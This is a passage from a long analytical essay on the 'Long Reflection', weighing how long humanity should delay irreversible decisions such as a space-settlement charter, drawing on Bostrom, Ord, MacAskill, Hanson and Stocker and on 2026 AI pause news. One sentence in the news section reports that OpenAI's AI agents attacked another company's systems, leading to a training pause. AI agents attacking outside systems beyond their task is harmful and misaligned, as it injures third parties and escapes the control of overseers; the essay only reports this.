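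The assumption about catastrophe also matters. If settlers would face the same dangers at the same rate, the members wouldn't lose anything to those dangers by waiting, so only the extra risk that delay creates should count against it.

Waiting 405 years would leave the members no better off than signing today, so the best delay is shorter. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) mentions a useful rule from a 2021 model by Binder. Under this rule, the best time to launch a dangerous AI system is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety has fallen to the background rate of risk.

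The same rule works for the charter if accuracy replaces safety. Suppose the yearly risk is 1%. If another year's study would raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81, the value of the choice rises by 1.25%, so the members should keep studying. Later, a year's study might raise accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.905, an improvement of about 0.6%, so they should stop. If the risk were 0.1%, both years would be worthwhile.

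### What people lose in the meantime

Bostrom wrote about the loss from delay more than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, which could support an enormous number of people. He estimated that if computers could run human minds, each second of delay in colonising our local group of galaxy clusters would lose the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives.

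Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, even though the loss from delay sounds like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, one year of delay loses about a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1%, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. By this reckoning, if the charter body waited four hundred years, the unused starlight would account for less than a millionth of the value at stake, and the risk of catastrophe during those years would matter far more.

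Delay looks worse to someone who cares less about later benefits. Economists often give benefits less weight for each year before they arrive. At a rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium value in his 2026 paper, the members would lose a third of the value by waiting about fourteen years, even with no risk of catastrophe. Few supporters of the Long Reflection would accept such a rate, because even a wonderful society ten thousand years from now would then count for practically nothing.

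In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they might have 1,400, if everyone's risk of death stayed as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies

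(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

That calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting until superintelligence is safer. When Bostrom includes it, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. An early launch is favoured if safety improves very fast, because most of the benefit of waiting comes soon, or very slowly, because waiting gains little, so the best delay is longest at rates in between.

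He also expects safety research to speed up once people can examine the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If people can also run tests during the pause, they do better to let the results decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing.

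The best delay depends on how long the people waiting can expect to live. Old and sick people have less time to spare, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens it. But if people became confident that another advance would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long.

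Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong objected that people would use a technically correct calculation about life-years to support a vague feeling that faster is better. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending the paper's moral view as the correct one, but that it might deserve a caucus in a moral parliament. When he introduced the paper on LessWrong, he said he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing existential risk, but had set it aside and might never write it. These short delays therefore follow from one moral view, and the best delay might be very different on a view that also counts future generations.

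The deaths are also a much stronger reason against delaying superintelligence than against delaying the charter, because doctors can keep curing diseases while the members debate who may own the stars. Arel would preserve this distinction by slowing dangerous uses of advanced AI and speeding up its use in medicine and education. He also suggests an "existential compromise", in which everyone on Earth could have almost any utopia they chose for as long as they wanted it. This would use a trivial share of cosmic resources, and the rest would stay untouched until the reflection was complete. Living people would then have little reason to oppose a long wait. However, if the AI needed for abundance is also the AI that could cause lock-in, people may have to delay both together, in which case Bostrom's figures apply.

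### When standing still is dangerous

Some economists argue that slower progress could make humanity less likely to survive. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts with state risk, its term for risk that depends on the technology people already have. For example, a world with nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent their use is in danger every year it stays that way. If *X* is the sum of the risks at every moment from now on, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*). Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which reduces *X*.

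Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage lasting 100 years, with a risk of 0.5% a year, before it reaches safety. *X* is then 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61%. If progress were twice as fast, *X* would be 0.25 and the chance would rise to 78%. If everyone stopped for an extra 100 years in the middle of the stage, *X* would be 1 and the chance would fall to 37%. Stopping forever would reduce the chance of survival to zero, because any constant risk will eventually be fatal.

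Wealth may also reduce risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result a Kuznets curve, a pattern in which some harm first rises and later falls as a society develops. Faster growth then brings the safer period forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, faster growth may make each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years. In that version, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. He also found conditions in which growth increases risk so strongly, and research becomes less productive so quickly, that catastrophe might be unavoidable at any rate of growth.

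These results depend on people responding sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. Humanity may then survive if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk finite, but faster growth makes the total infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how the response could also fail if a powerful AI's values are locked in before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, since people may then never take the safety measures that the model relies on.

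Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as the first mirror-image bacterium, rather than from living with what already exists. If doubling the pace of such experiments exactly doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period is half as long. If the yearly risk more than doubles, hurrying makes survival less likely. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate may be finite, because growth can raise transition risk as it lowers state risk.

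This argument gives the charter body a strong reason not to stop technology while it thinks, but only a weak reason not to postpone the vote. Signing a permanent charter is itself a transition, and the members can delay it while engineers make nuclear weapons, laboratories and AI systems safer. They should still ask whether waiting would keep humanity in a dangerous state. If they believe people will be safe only after some have moved to other stars, they could send out a small settlement under temporary rules and keep reflecting, provided that those rules could later be changed.

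### From a million years to a few

Proposals for how long to reflect range from a few years to a million. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more before making major irreversible changes. He thinks people could reasonably take even longer before a project like settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach. MacAskill has spoken of ten thousand years and allowed that reflection might last a million. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that a few years will be enough with help from AI.

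The earlier formula shows how safe the wait would have to be in each case. As before, the study is right nine times in ten, and the members compare waiting for it with signing charter A today.

| Length of the reflection | Highest extra yearly risk at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 in 13 |
| 300 years | 1 in 740 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million |

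In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550. If waiting caused all of that risk, the members would break even after about 220 years, so even three centuries would be too long. This is a good reason for Ord to put existential security before the Long Reflection. The longer proposals make sense only for a civilisation far safer than ours, and the million-year version requires a level of safety that would be very hard to verify.

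A delay of only a few years would avoid most of this difficulty. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* bases this estimate on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They argue that once AI can do the work of researchers, total research could grow so quickly that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. *For A Deep Reflection* adds its own, stronger claim that a few years might achieve more than a thousand years of human reflection.

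If a century's progress takes four years, progress is 25 times as fast as before. At that pace, 300 years of reflection would take 12 years, 1,000 would take 40, and 10,000 would take 400. AI might become much faster still, which would make these figures too high. But the 2025 estimate more clearly supports compressing Ord's centuries into roughly a decade than compressing a thousand years into a few years.

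Technological progress may also be a poor guide to moral progress. More researchers and more trials will probably produce better batteries because engineers can test a battery by using it, but there is no comparable test for a moral argument. People may also need to do some of the work at human speed, such as talking to their opponents, living under new institutions and raising children who see things differently. If a tenth of a thousand-year reflection has to happen at that speed, the whole process will take at least a hundred years however fast the machines are. The reader who replied to the essay argued that nearly all of it would happen at human speed, because AI is poor at genuinely creative thinking. That is a risky assumption about a technology that is changing so fast. The blogger invites readers to compare Fable, a recent model from Anthropic, with the AI systems of 2023 and then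 imagine another decade or more of similar improvement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that rapid progress would bring new technologies and political upheavals that force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people couldn't always leave the work to later AI systems. AI would let the members reflect more before each choice only if it sped up reflection more than it sped up shipbuilding. That might justify holding back particular technologies for a while, though it's unclear who could enforce such a restriction.

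Still, a short and imperfect reflection can be better than a long and careful one. At a yearly risk of 1%, five years of study with an accuracy of 0.65 gives an expected value of 61.8, while forty years with an accuracy of 0.9 gives 60.2. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the longer study is better, with an expected value of 86.5 against 64.7. If the members think they are in great danger, they should take whatever improvement AI can offer quickly. If they are fairly safe, accuracy matters much more to them than speed.

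### Should doubters want less reflection?

The blogger has another argument for people who don't think more reflection would improve decisions. Society is unlikely to reflect exactly the right amount now, so anyone who thinks it shouldn't reflect more before big decisions should probably want it to reflect less. Few people would argue for less reflection before settling the universe.

If nobody chose the current amount of reflection for a good reason, it would be a surprising coincidence if that amount were the best. This is a fair challenge to someone who objects to reflection out of habit. For example, a government that spends six months designing its flag and an afternoon on its charter probably hasn't given either the right amount of time.

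But the argument is weaker against the members who want to vote this year. The earlier reflection can't be undone, so they can only decide whether to do more, and they don't want to. They might agree that the body should have voted sooner, so they can accept the blogger's conclusion and still want to vote now.

The argument also supports a longer delay without supporting any particular length. Someone could welcome another five years and reject another five hundred, since the first few years of study might settle the easiest questions while the risk accumulates every year. Someone could also consistently prefer a long delay to voting now, and voting now to a short delay. If the members need at least twenty years to train specialists in the welfare of digital minds, a one-year delay might expose them to the risk without any of the benefit.

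The blogger is right that careful thought usually improves decisions, but whether to delay also depends on how much it improves them. In the charter example, where the yearly risk is 1%, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.61 justifies a delay of less than two years.

### How survival and reflection affect each other's value

Arel's comparison of work on reflection with work to prevent extinction involves a trade-off similar to the one the members face over their vote. Success at each makes the other more valuable, because reflection can't help anyone if humanity dies out first, and survival is worth more if people are likely to use it well.

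The formula that reproduces his break-even case, *S* × (1 + *R* × (*M* − 1)), gives the size of this effect. At his values for the chance of survival (*S* = 44%), the chance of successful reflection (*R* = 33%) and the benefit of success (*M* = 10), one more percentage point of either chance adds about 0.04 to the result. If the chance of successful reflection doubled to 66%, one more point of survival would add about 0.07. If the chance of survival doubled to 88%, one more point of successful reflection would add about 0.08.

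Arel was surprised that even an infinite benefit would make reflection only 4/3 times as valuable as preventing extinction. He gives the result in his summary without the steps, so what follows is a reconstruction. When *M* is 10, the value of a point of reflection divided by the value of a point of survival is 9*S* / (1 + 9*R*). As *M* grows without limit, this ratio approaches *S* / *R*. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

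1 + 1 / (9*R*).

If *R* is one third, an unlimited benefit makes reflection exactly 4/3 as valuable relative to survival as it was when *M* was 10. The figure would be about 2.1 if *R* were 10%, and about 12 if *R* were 1%. The chance of survival cancels out, so the surprising result comes entirely from how likely successful reflection already is.

Arel's result is therefore much less general than it appears. A one-in-three chance that humanity will examine every crucial consideration and act on the answer is optimistic, given how few people work on the problem and how hard it would be to get governments to cooperate. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny has more reason to care how large the benefit could be. But they may also have less reason to expect progress, because whatever makes success unlikely could also make the odds hard to improve.

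The same model can help evaluate a delay. Suppose a longer reflection would raise the chance of success from 33% to 43%, with Arel's other figures unchanged. The future's expected value would then stay the same if the chance of survival fell from 44% to about 36%, so the delay is worthwhile if survival stays above that level. Members who care only about survival will reject this trade, while those who care only about making the best choice may accept a far larger drop in survival than they should.

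Arel's break-even figures also assume that reflection doesn't significantly increase the risk of extinction, which might not hold during a long wait in a dangerous period. He thinks reflection might instead reduce the risk, since a thorough examination could reveal dangerous technologies before anyone builds them. The warning about mirror-image bacteria is a small example. He suggests this could be the main benefit of reflection, though he leaves it out of his calculation. The order of the charter body's work therefore matters as much as the length of the delay, because if members begin with the considerations that bear on survival, their early findings can make the later years of waiting safer.

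## Keeping options open while reflection goes on

If the charter body postpones its vote to reflect, others will keep making decisions. A single launch by a state outside the body could settle who owns the nearest stars. The members therefore have to agree on what to hold back, how to enforce this, and what everyone may do in the meantime.

### What has to wait

Ord would delay only steps that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. People could still make minor or reversible changes and do things they are already confident are good. They could also keep studying and debating the delayed steps.

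Ord suggests that humanity might adopt a guiding principle of minimising lock-in, or preserving its options. But some options, such as deliberate extinction, would eliminate all others. It seems to follow that people should rule out such options for good, locking in only the minimisation of lock-in. Ord calls this principle elegant and reasonable but thinks people could probably improve on it. They could put such options out of reach for a time, or require a large supermajority to choose them. This would help prevent accidental extinction but still let later generations choose extinction if, improbably, they found that it was for the best.

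He treats existential security the same way. A commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is a small lock-in that prevents much larger ones, and people could make it very hard to overturn without making it permanent. Most constitutions work like this, but the draft charter bars amendment altogether.

To apply Ord's rule to space, the members have to say which projects nobody could call back. One writer on space ethics, in a discussion on the EA Forum, would hold back probes that carry microbes to other stars, probes that copy themselves, and independent colonies that could found further colonies. These would wait until people had shown that they could limit the suffering such projects might cause. Settlement within the solar system could go ahead, since it may be easier to govern. The body might sort its own projects like this:

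| Project | During the reflection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying other stars by telescope | Proceed | It commits nobody to anything. |
| Building a town on Mars | Proceed, with inspections | Earth can still reach it if something goes wrong. |
| Sending microbes to a distant planet | Wait | They may spread, and nobody can recall them. |
| Launching a probe that copies itself | Wait | Its copies may reach the whole galaxy. |
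| Improving starship engines | Unclear | Nobody has to use them, but other states can copy the designs. |

Better engines make the ban easier to break, and a similar difficulty arises with AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to current, safe applications. But a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out a problem with such bans in general: if the rest of science keeps advancing, the forbidden system becomes easier to build and the restrictions must tighten. A ban that needs only a few inspectors at first might need thousands a century later.

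### Conditions for a good waiting period

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists conditions for a viatopia, including abundance and good public debate. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, motivate and help people to reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. It should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

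Stability can conflict with keeping options open, because an arrangement that nobody can overturn removes the option of replacing it. MacAskill doesn't say how much stability is enough. Ord's supermajorities are one possible compromise, although they give a determined minority a veto.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wanted cultures to remain diverse and people to move fairly freely between them, because migration gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He also wanted to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require limits on how populous a country could become. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that once the most attractive country reached its limit, nobody else could move there, so migration would stop providing evidence. Migration can also be misleading, because people will leave a society that raises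 many children for a slightly more pleasant one that raises none, although the second couldn't survive without the first.

### A convention at the start of the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's list describes a goal, but societies would still need a way to reach it. *Idea*, a January note by MacAskill (2026), proposes an international convention for the start of the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology, including AI itself, advance much faster. The proposal sets out definite steps, though he presents it as unfinished work that he doesn't currently plan to pursue.

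Governments would first agree on a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, guided by technical tests, AI investment figures and economic indicators. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point and to host a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal the leading AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, such as new weapons, the rights of digital beings, claims to resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

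MacAskill wants the convention to start before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country becomes too strong for the others to pressure. But he also wants it to start late enough that politicians can see what is coming and delegates can get useful advice from AI. The AI systems that give the best advice may also be the most dangerous, so there may be no date that meets all these requirements.

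Even the leading country might have reason to pause. MacAskill argues that it could stop for a month without losing its lead if it was much more than a month ahead, and that cooperation would make its rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Its politicians might also want time to think, since they hold power now and can't predict whether they will keep it.

It is harder to see what would make that country keep its promises afterwards. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say at the convention, just as it wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter. If it then became far more powerful than everyone else, nobody could force it to obey the treaties. He suggests that the delegates could build in guarantees, such as requiring any further AI development to go through an international project. He also notes that narrower treaties, such as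 the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, have worked much better than attempts at world government. That is more encouraging for a ban on claiming stars, which is fairly narrow, than for a convention that has to settle a dozen large questions in a month.

A reader of the proposal asked what would happen if the explosion never came. Governments might neglect gradual dangers while they wait for the threshold, or the panel might announce an explosion that wasn't happening. The reader also saw one advantage in this doubt. Governments that don't believe in the explosion might promise more because they never expect to have to keep those promises.

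### Extending a short pause

A month is far too short to examine every crucial consideration. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill explains how it could lead to a longer period of reflection, through a process he calls bootstrapping. At the end of the month, the people in charge may see that they need more time and add another month, then several more. Similarly, a constitutional convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process could last for months or for thousands of years, depending on how much reflection people turned out to need.

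The main advantage is that nobody has to agree to a long delay at the start. A leading country might accept a one-month delay even if it would never accept a century, and it could make each later decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has now. MacAskill thinks this can also deepen reflection, because leaders who think a little harder about a decision may realise they should think much harder.

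Arel adds that the extensions might continue because research into possible futures uncovers new crucial considerations, each of which gives people a reason to investigate further before they commit. If the charter body found in its first year that digital minds might outnumber people, it would probably want a second year to work out what to do about voting.

A pause that depends on repeated extensions is fragile because any vote can end it. Suppose a pause starts at one month and each extension has a 90% chance of passing. If every extension lasts one month, the pause needs fourteen of them to reach fifteen months, and it has about a 23% chance of getting there. If the extensions last two, four and eight months, it needs only three, and the chance is about 73%. Longer extensions protect the pause from an impatient majority, but they also prolong a pause that isn't working.

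Bootstrapping also works like MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses each secure period in power to obtain a longer one. Forethought presents it as the positive version of that process. The people who decide on extensions are reflecting if they learn more and remain free to stop, but they are entrenching themselves if each extension also gives them more police and fewer opponents. The two cases may look much the same from outside for the first few extensions.

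### Preparing several plans

Bootstrapping can't begin unless somebody wants the first pause. Arel thinks people could encourage leaders to want one by developing many rival plans for a viatopia before anyone can carry one out. Leaders may simply adopt a plan if it is the only detailed one available when AI becomes powerful enough to implement it, but having dozens of attractive plans will give them an obvious reason to stop and compare. He calls this the diversity mechanism.

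He bases it on a prediction that as AI becomes better at carrying out plans, execution will become easy and choosing goals will become the hard part. People under pressure would then tend to use whatever detailed proposals already existed, since they would have no time to write new ones.

The charter body is in this position. It has one finished draft, and the members who want to vote this year can point out that there is nothing else to vote for. If the cautious members commissioned four more drafts, including one that lets later assemblies amend every clause and one that gives digital minds a fixed share of seats, the body would have to discuss how the drafts differ.

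But several plans may also produce several factions. If each plan is backed by a government with ships, each government could have a reason to launch before the others. People are more likely to compare the plans if the body has already stopped launches, so the diversity mechanism probably works better as an addition to a pause than as a way to obtain one. Arel also suggests running several kinds of society side by side, in real places or in simulations, so that people can learn from the results. This would test the plans, provided that no society could destroy or absorb the others.

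### The existential compromise

People have to give something up even in a well-designed pause, and most of them don't care much about the distant future. Arel's existential compromise would guarantee them a good life in return for staying within the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until the reflection is complete.

Arel argues that this would satisfy most people because they don't try to get the most out of even their own lives, and stop looking for more once they have what they want. The idea developed from a suggestion by Bostrom and Shulman that ordinary beings might reach a compromise with "super-beneficiaries", minds that could gain far more from resources than humans can.

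A limit on settlement would be much easier to enforce if it were set at the solar system rather than the galaxy. A message crosses the planetary part of the solar system in hours but takes about a hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy. If people could settle anywhere in the Milky Way, a colony near the edge could launch ships to other galaxies long before anyone on Earth found out. Allowing people to settle the galaxy would also mean deciding how to use some hundred billion stars before the reflection had finished.

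The guarantee needs limits, because some people's chosen utopia might include owning digital minds, and the members have yet to work out the moral standing of those minds. If the compromise permits such ownership forever, it locks in an answer to that question. The body could promise everyone health, security and plenty immediately, and postpone any decision on rights over other minds.

The compromise would also do little for people who want power over others or want to be first. A comfortable life at home would not satisfy someone who hopes to found an empire in space. Arel's proposal would leave fewer people with a reason to break the ban, but it would still need a way to stop the rest.

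### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, doubts that anyone could prevent irreversible change without controlling almost everything. He argues that most large changes in society come from many people making similar small choices, which within a few decades add up to a change so broad that it would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few particular disasters, such as nuclear war. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

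Suppose the charter body bans departures and nothing else. Over the next fifty years, nearly everyone might start taking moral advice from the same two or three AI systems. This could happen without any government choosing it or any single user making much difference, but by the end few people might still be able to judge whether the advice was good. The ban would have kept the stars unclaimed, but the people who were going to decide what to do with them would have narrower views.

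Ord's rule partly answers the objection, because people would hold back only particular bold steps and accept that society will change, sometimes irreversibly, in many other ways. Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important actions. So the two are closer on a temporary ban on starships than the title of Hanson's essay suggests. They differ more over how much such a ban would protect. A narrow ban protects a lot if the most important lock-ins come from identifiable steps, like launching a probe, but much less if they come from gradual, correlated change. In that case, people would have to find ways to keep a society's thinking diverse without prohibition.

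In a discussion on the EA Forum, one reader accepted that the Long Reflection sounded dystopian but thought the likely alternatives were worse, including destruction by AI or values distorted by economic pressure. The reader added that humans lived in fairly static societies for most of their history. Hanson replied that he would prefer an uncontrolled society of emulated minds (human brains copied onto computers) to a reflection that never ended. He also had little confidence that the rules people imposed after reflecting would improve such a society. Arrangements for delay cannot remove this second doubt, because it concerns the quality of the reflection.

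### Stocker's objection

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, the essayist Felix Stocker criticizes Ord's plan for humanity to become safe first and reflect afterwards. He argues that people can't become safe without making the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. His main example is nuclear war. The weapons are well understood, and the danger lies in the rivalry between states. Removing that danger might take a world government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either could shape everything that follows.

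He makes a similar point about the people who would do the reflecting. MacAskill has imagined that they might enhance their intelligence first. But whether humans should alter themselves in this way is surely one of the main questions for the reflection, and people who had already done so might find that question hard to judge.

Ord accepts part of this. He acknowledges the tension in locking in some constraints to prevent a larger lock-in, so he prefers commitments that are very hard, but not impossible, to overturn. He also thinks some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, in which case people should study them while still working to make humanity safe. With these replies, the phases overlap, and the force of Stocker's objection depends on how reversible the safety measures are. Two nuclear powers that let each other's inspectors count warheads could later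 end the arrangement, whereas a world government with the only army would be much harder to undo. The objection is strongest if only the second kind of measure would make people safe, and neither Stocker nor Ord has shown whether that is so.

Stocker next argues that a race to explore the galaxy could end the reflection. If the first group to explore would gain more by leaving than by waiting, it will leave. Others can work this out too, so they expect the reflection to fail, which makes waiting even less attractive. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep the reflection from collapsing.

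Suppose a state values a completed reflection at 10 and expects nothing if another state breaks the ban first. It could leave now and claim stars worth 6, so it will wait only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all the others will hold back. With ten other states, each independently 95% likely to hold back, that chance is just under 60%, so the state leaves. If inspections make each of them 97% likely to hold back, the chance rises to about 74%, and the state waits. The others could also refuse to recognise any claim made during the ban, which would make leaving worth less than 6.

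A small loss of trust can start the race, and more participants make it more likely, but it isn't inevitable. A few states with expensive ships might avoid it through inspections. If any wealthy person could build a starship, inspectors would have to watch everyone, and Stocker's prediction would become much more plausible.

He also doubts it would be right to ask five hundred generations to give up their own interests for people in the remote future. The existential compromise is a fairly direct reply, since those generations would live very well if abundance isn't delayed too.

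Stocker thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that reflection could be quick. He cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. If answers came from computation alone, such a machine might finish in days. He responds that people would still have to build the machine safely, and might make irreversible mistakes while doing so. The same problem applies to the shorter reflections that AI is supposed to make possible. A five-year reflection leaves less time for somebody to break the ban than a longer one would, but the years before it begins are just as dangerous.

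### Whether a pause would make people worse at thinking

The EA Forum critic who questioned MacAskill's ideas about migration was mainly worried that the Long Reflection would become a great stagnation. The critic was writing a red-team exercise and chose a harsh version of the proposal, in which people restrict economic growth as well as settlement. The critic argued that contact with the physical world keeps people reasonable. Tribes that believed too many false things could no longer hunt, armies that misjudged their enemies lost, and firms that misunderstood their customers went bankrupt. Without these tests, the critic expected ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or help someone win status.

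Economic growth also matters, because while an economy grows, most people can become better off without taking anything from others. When growth stops, people can gain only at one another's expense, and moral arguments become useful for justifying those gains. The critic expected such a society to produce a lot of moral propaganda, written by people who had decided in advance that they were the deserving ones. The critic's example of a society that gained little from withdrawal was Japan, which, as far as the critic knew, did not use its centuries of seclusion to make any great advance.

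These examples are better evidence about factual beliefs than about moral ones. A slave-owning army can win its wars, and a profitable firm can sell cruel products. The critic answers that engineering and trade train people to follow an argument and admit mistakes, and that these habits carry over into ethics. That may be partly true, but successful engineers and merchants also ran the slave trade.

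The simplest reply is that growth could continue for a long time even under a ban on leaving the solar system. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the sun's full output. A reflection of a few centuries could therefore take place in a growing, competitive economy. The critic's worry applies mainly to the longest proposals, such as a reflection of ten thousand years, because growth could not continue that long if it keeps requiring more energy.

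*For A Deep Reflection* gives a reason not to reflect and settle space at the same time, as the critic would prefer: groups competing to grab resources might destroy most of the value that reflection was meant to find. A society can win the competition for stars without doing anything good with them.

A reader of the critic's essay noted that many people become committed altruists because they see something terrible and want to stop it. In a world that had already dealt with its worst troubles, fewer people might form their values this way, and the reflection might reach different conclusions. The reader didn't claim that these would be worse, but a calm, safe waiting period isn't neutral, because the conditions under which people reflect help shape their answers.

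### When the guardian won't let go

Some institution has to enforce the delay, and it may become permanent. Hanson expects that people who have lived for generations in a world devoted to discussing values would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop, and the regime might last forever. Stocker similarly asks why people capable of spending ten thousand years on philosophy together would ever want to finish.

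The voting rule can't solve this by itself. If a hundred members need ninety votes to permit departures, eleven of them can keep everyone at home indefinitely. If the ban instead lapses unless sixty members renew it, forty-one can open the galaxy to anyone with ships. Wrongly allowing departures looks worse than wrongly banning them, because nobody can recall the ships, while a later assembly can still lift a ban. But the assembly can lift it only as long as it can overrule the people who enforce it.

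The body could therefore keep the guardian weak except in its power to stop ships. The guardian might have inspectors at launch sites, but no army on the ground, no control over what people publish, and no say in whether the ban continues. Several states could supply the inspectors, so that no single state commanded all of them. Expiry dates and staged commitments might also help. None of this is certain to work, because a force that can stop every ship is also well placed to demand more power. That risk grows with the length of the delay and the number of activities under control, which is another reason to restrict as little as Ord suggests.

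### What happened to calls for delay in 2026

In 2026, some of the people who would have to agree to such a delay were discussing a much smaller one. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment.

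The US government was less willing. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That month he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Axios reported that the United States and China did agree to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its AI agents attacked another company's systems, and it announced a broader pause in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

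These calls and pauses concern safety and control, and none sets aside time to reflect on humanity's ultimate goals. They offer some support for the first step of bootstrapping, since a leading company did stop work when it had a definite fault to repair. The later steps would require leaders to extend a pause after the engineers had finished, to think about what the technology should be for. OpenAI's condition for resuming is evidence against such an extension, because it would let training restart as soon as the safeguards were ready.

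## Would reflection converge on good answers?

Even if every state respected the ban on departures and the charter body got its years of study, Hanson would doubt that the rules its members chose would do any good. Supporters of reflection often reply that people who think long and carefully enough will agree, but this reply conflates three claims.

### Stability, convergence and correctness

A reflector's view is stable if it has stopped changing and would not change with more thought. Views converge if different reflectors end up with the same one. A view is correct if it is right about what matters, assuming there is anything to be right about. Stability, convergence and correctness can each occur without the other two.

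Two members might study digital minds for forty years, after which one is permanently convinced that only happiness matters and the other that only freedom does. Their views are stable, but they disagree, and if friendship matters too, both are wrong.

Or all the members might take moral advice from the same AI system and change their minds together whenever its makers update it. They would agree no matter when the inquiry ended, but their conclusion would depend on when it ended.

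A correct view can also be unstable and held by only one person. For example, a junior delegate might see exactly what is wrong with the charter's treatment of digital minds, but persuade nobody and change her mind the same day after a better speaker argues against her.

The members can observe stability and agreement but not correctness, so they will be tempted to treat agreement as proof. If people with different upbringings and methods separately reach the same answer, one good explanation is that the answer is true. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they read each other's drafts all along, because it then has many other possible explanations.

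An example in *For A Deep Reflection* shows how bad a confident mistake could be. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. Under a critical-level view, it is the sum of how far each person's well-being is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the charter would create a trillion minds with a well-being of 1 each, the result is worth plus one trillion to a totalist and minus nine trillion to a critical-level theorist. If the members all converged on totalism and it was false, they might fill the galaxy with lives they should not have created.

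### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers look for a reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The charter body could use this method.

1. The members write down the moral judgements they are most sure of when they are calm and have nothing to gain. They agree that nobody may own a person and that anyone may own a computer program.
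2. They look for a principle that explains these judgements, and try "nobody may own a being that can suffer".
3. They apply the principle to new cases. It turns out that some of the programs that steer the ships can suffer, so the principle forbids owning them.
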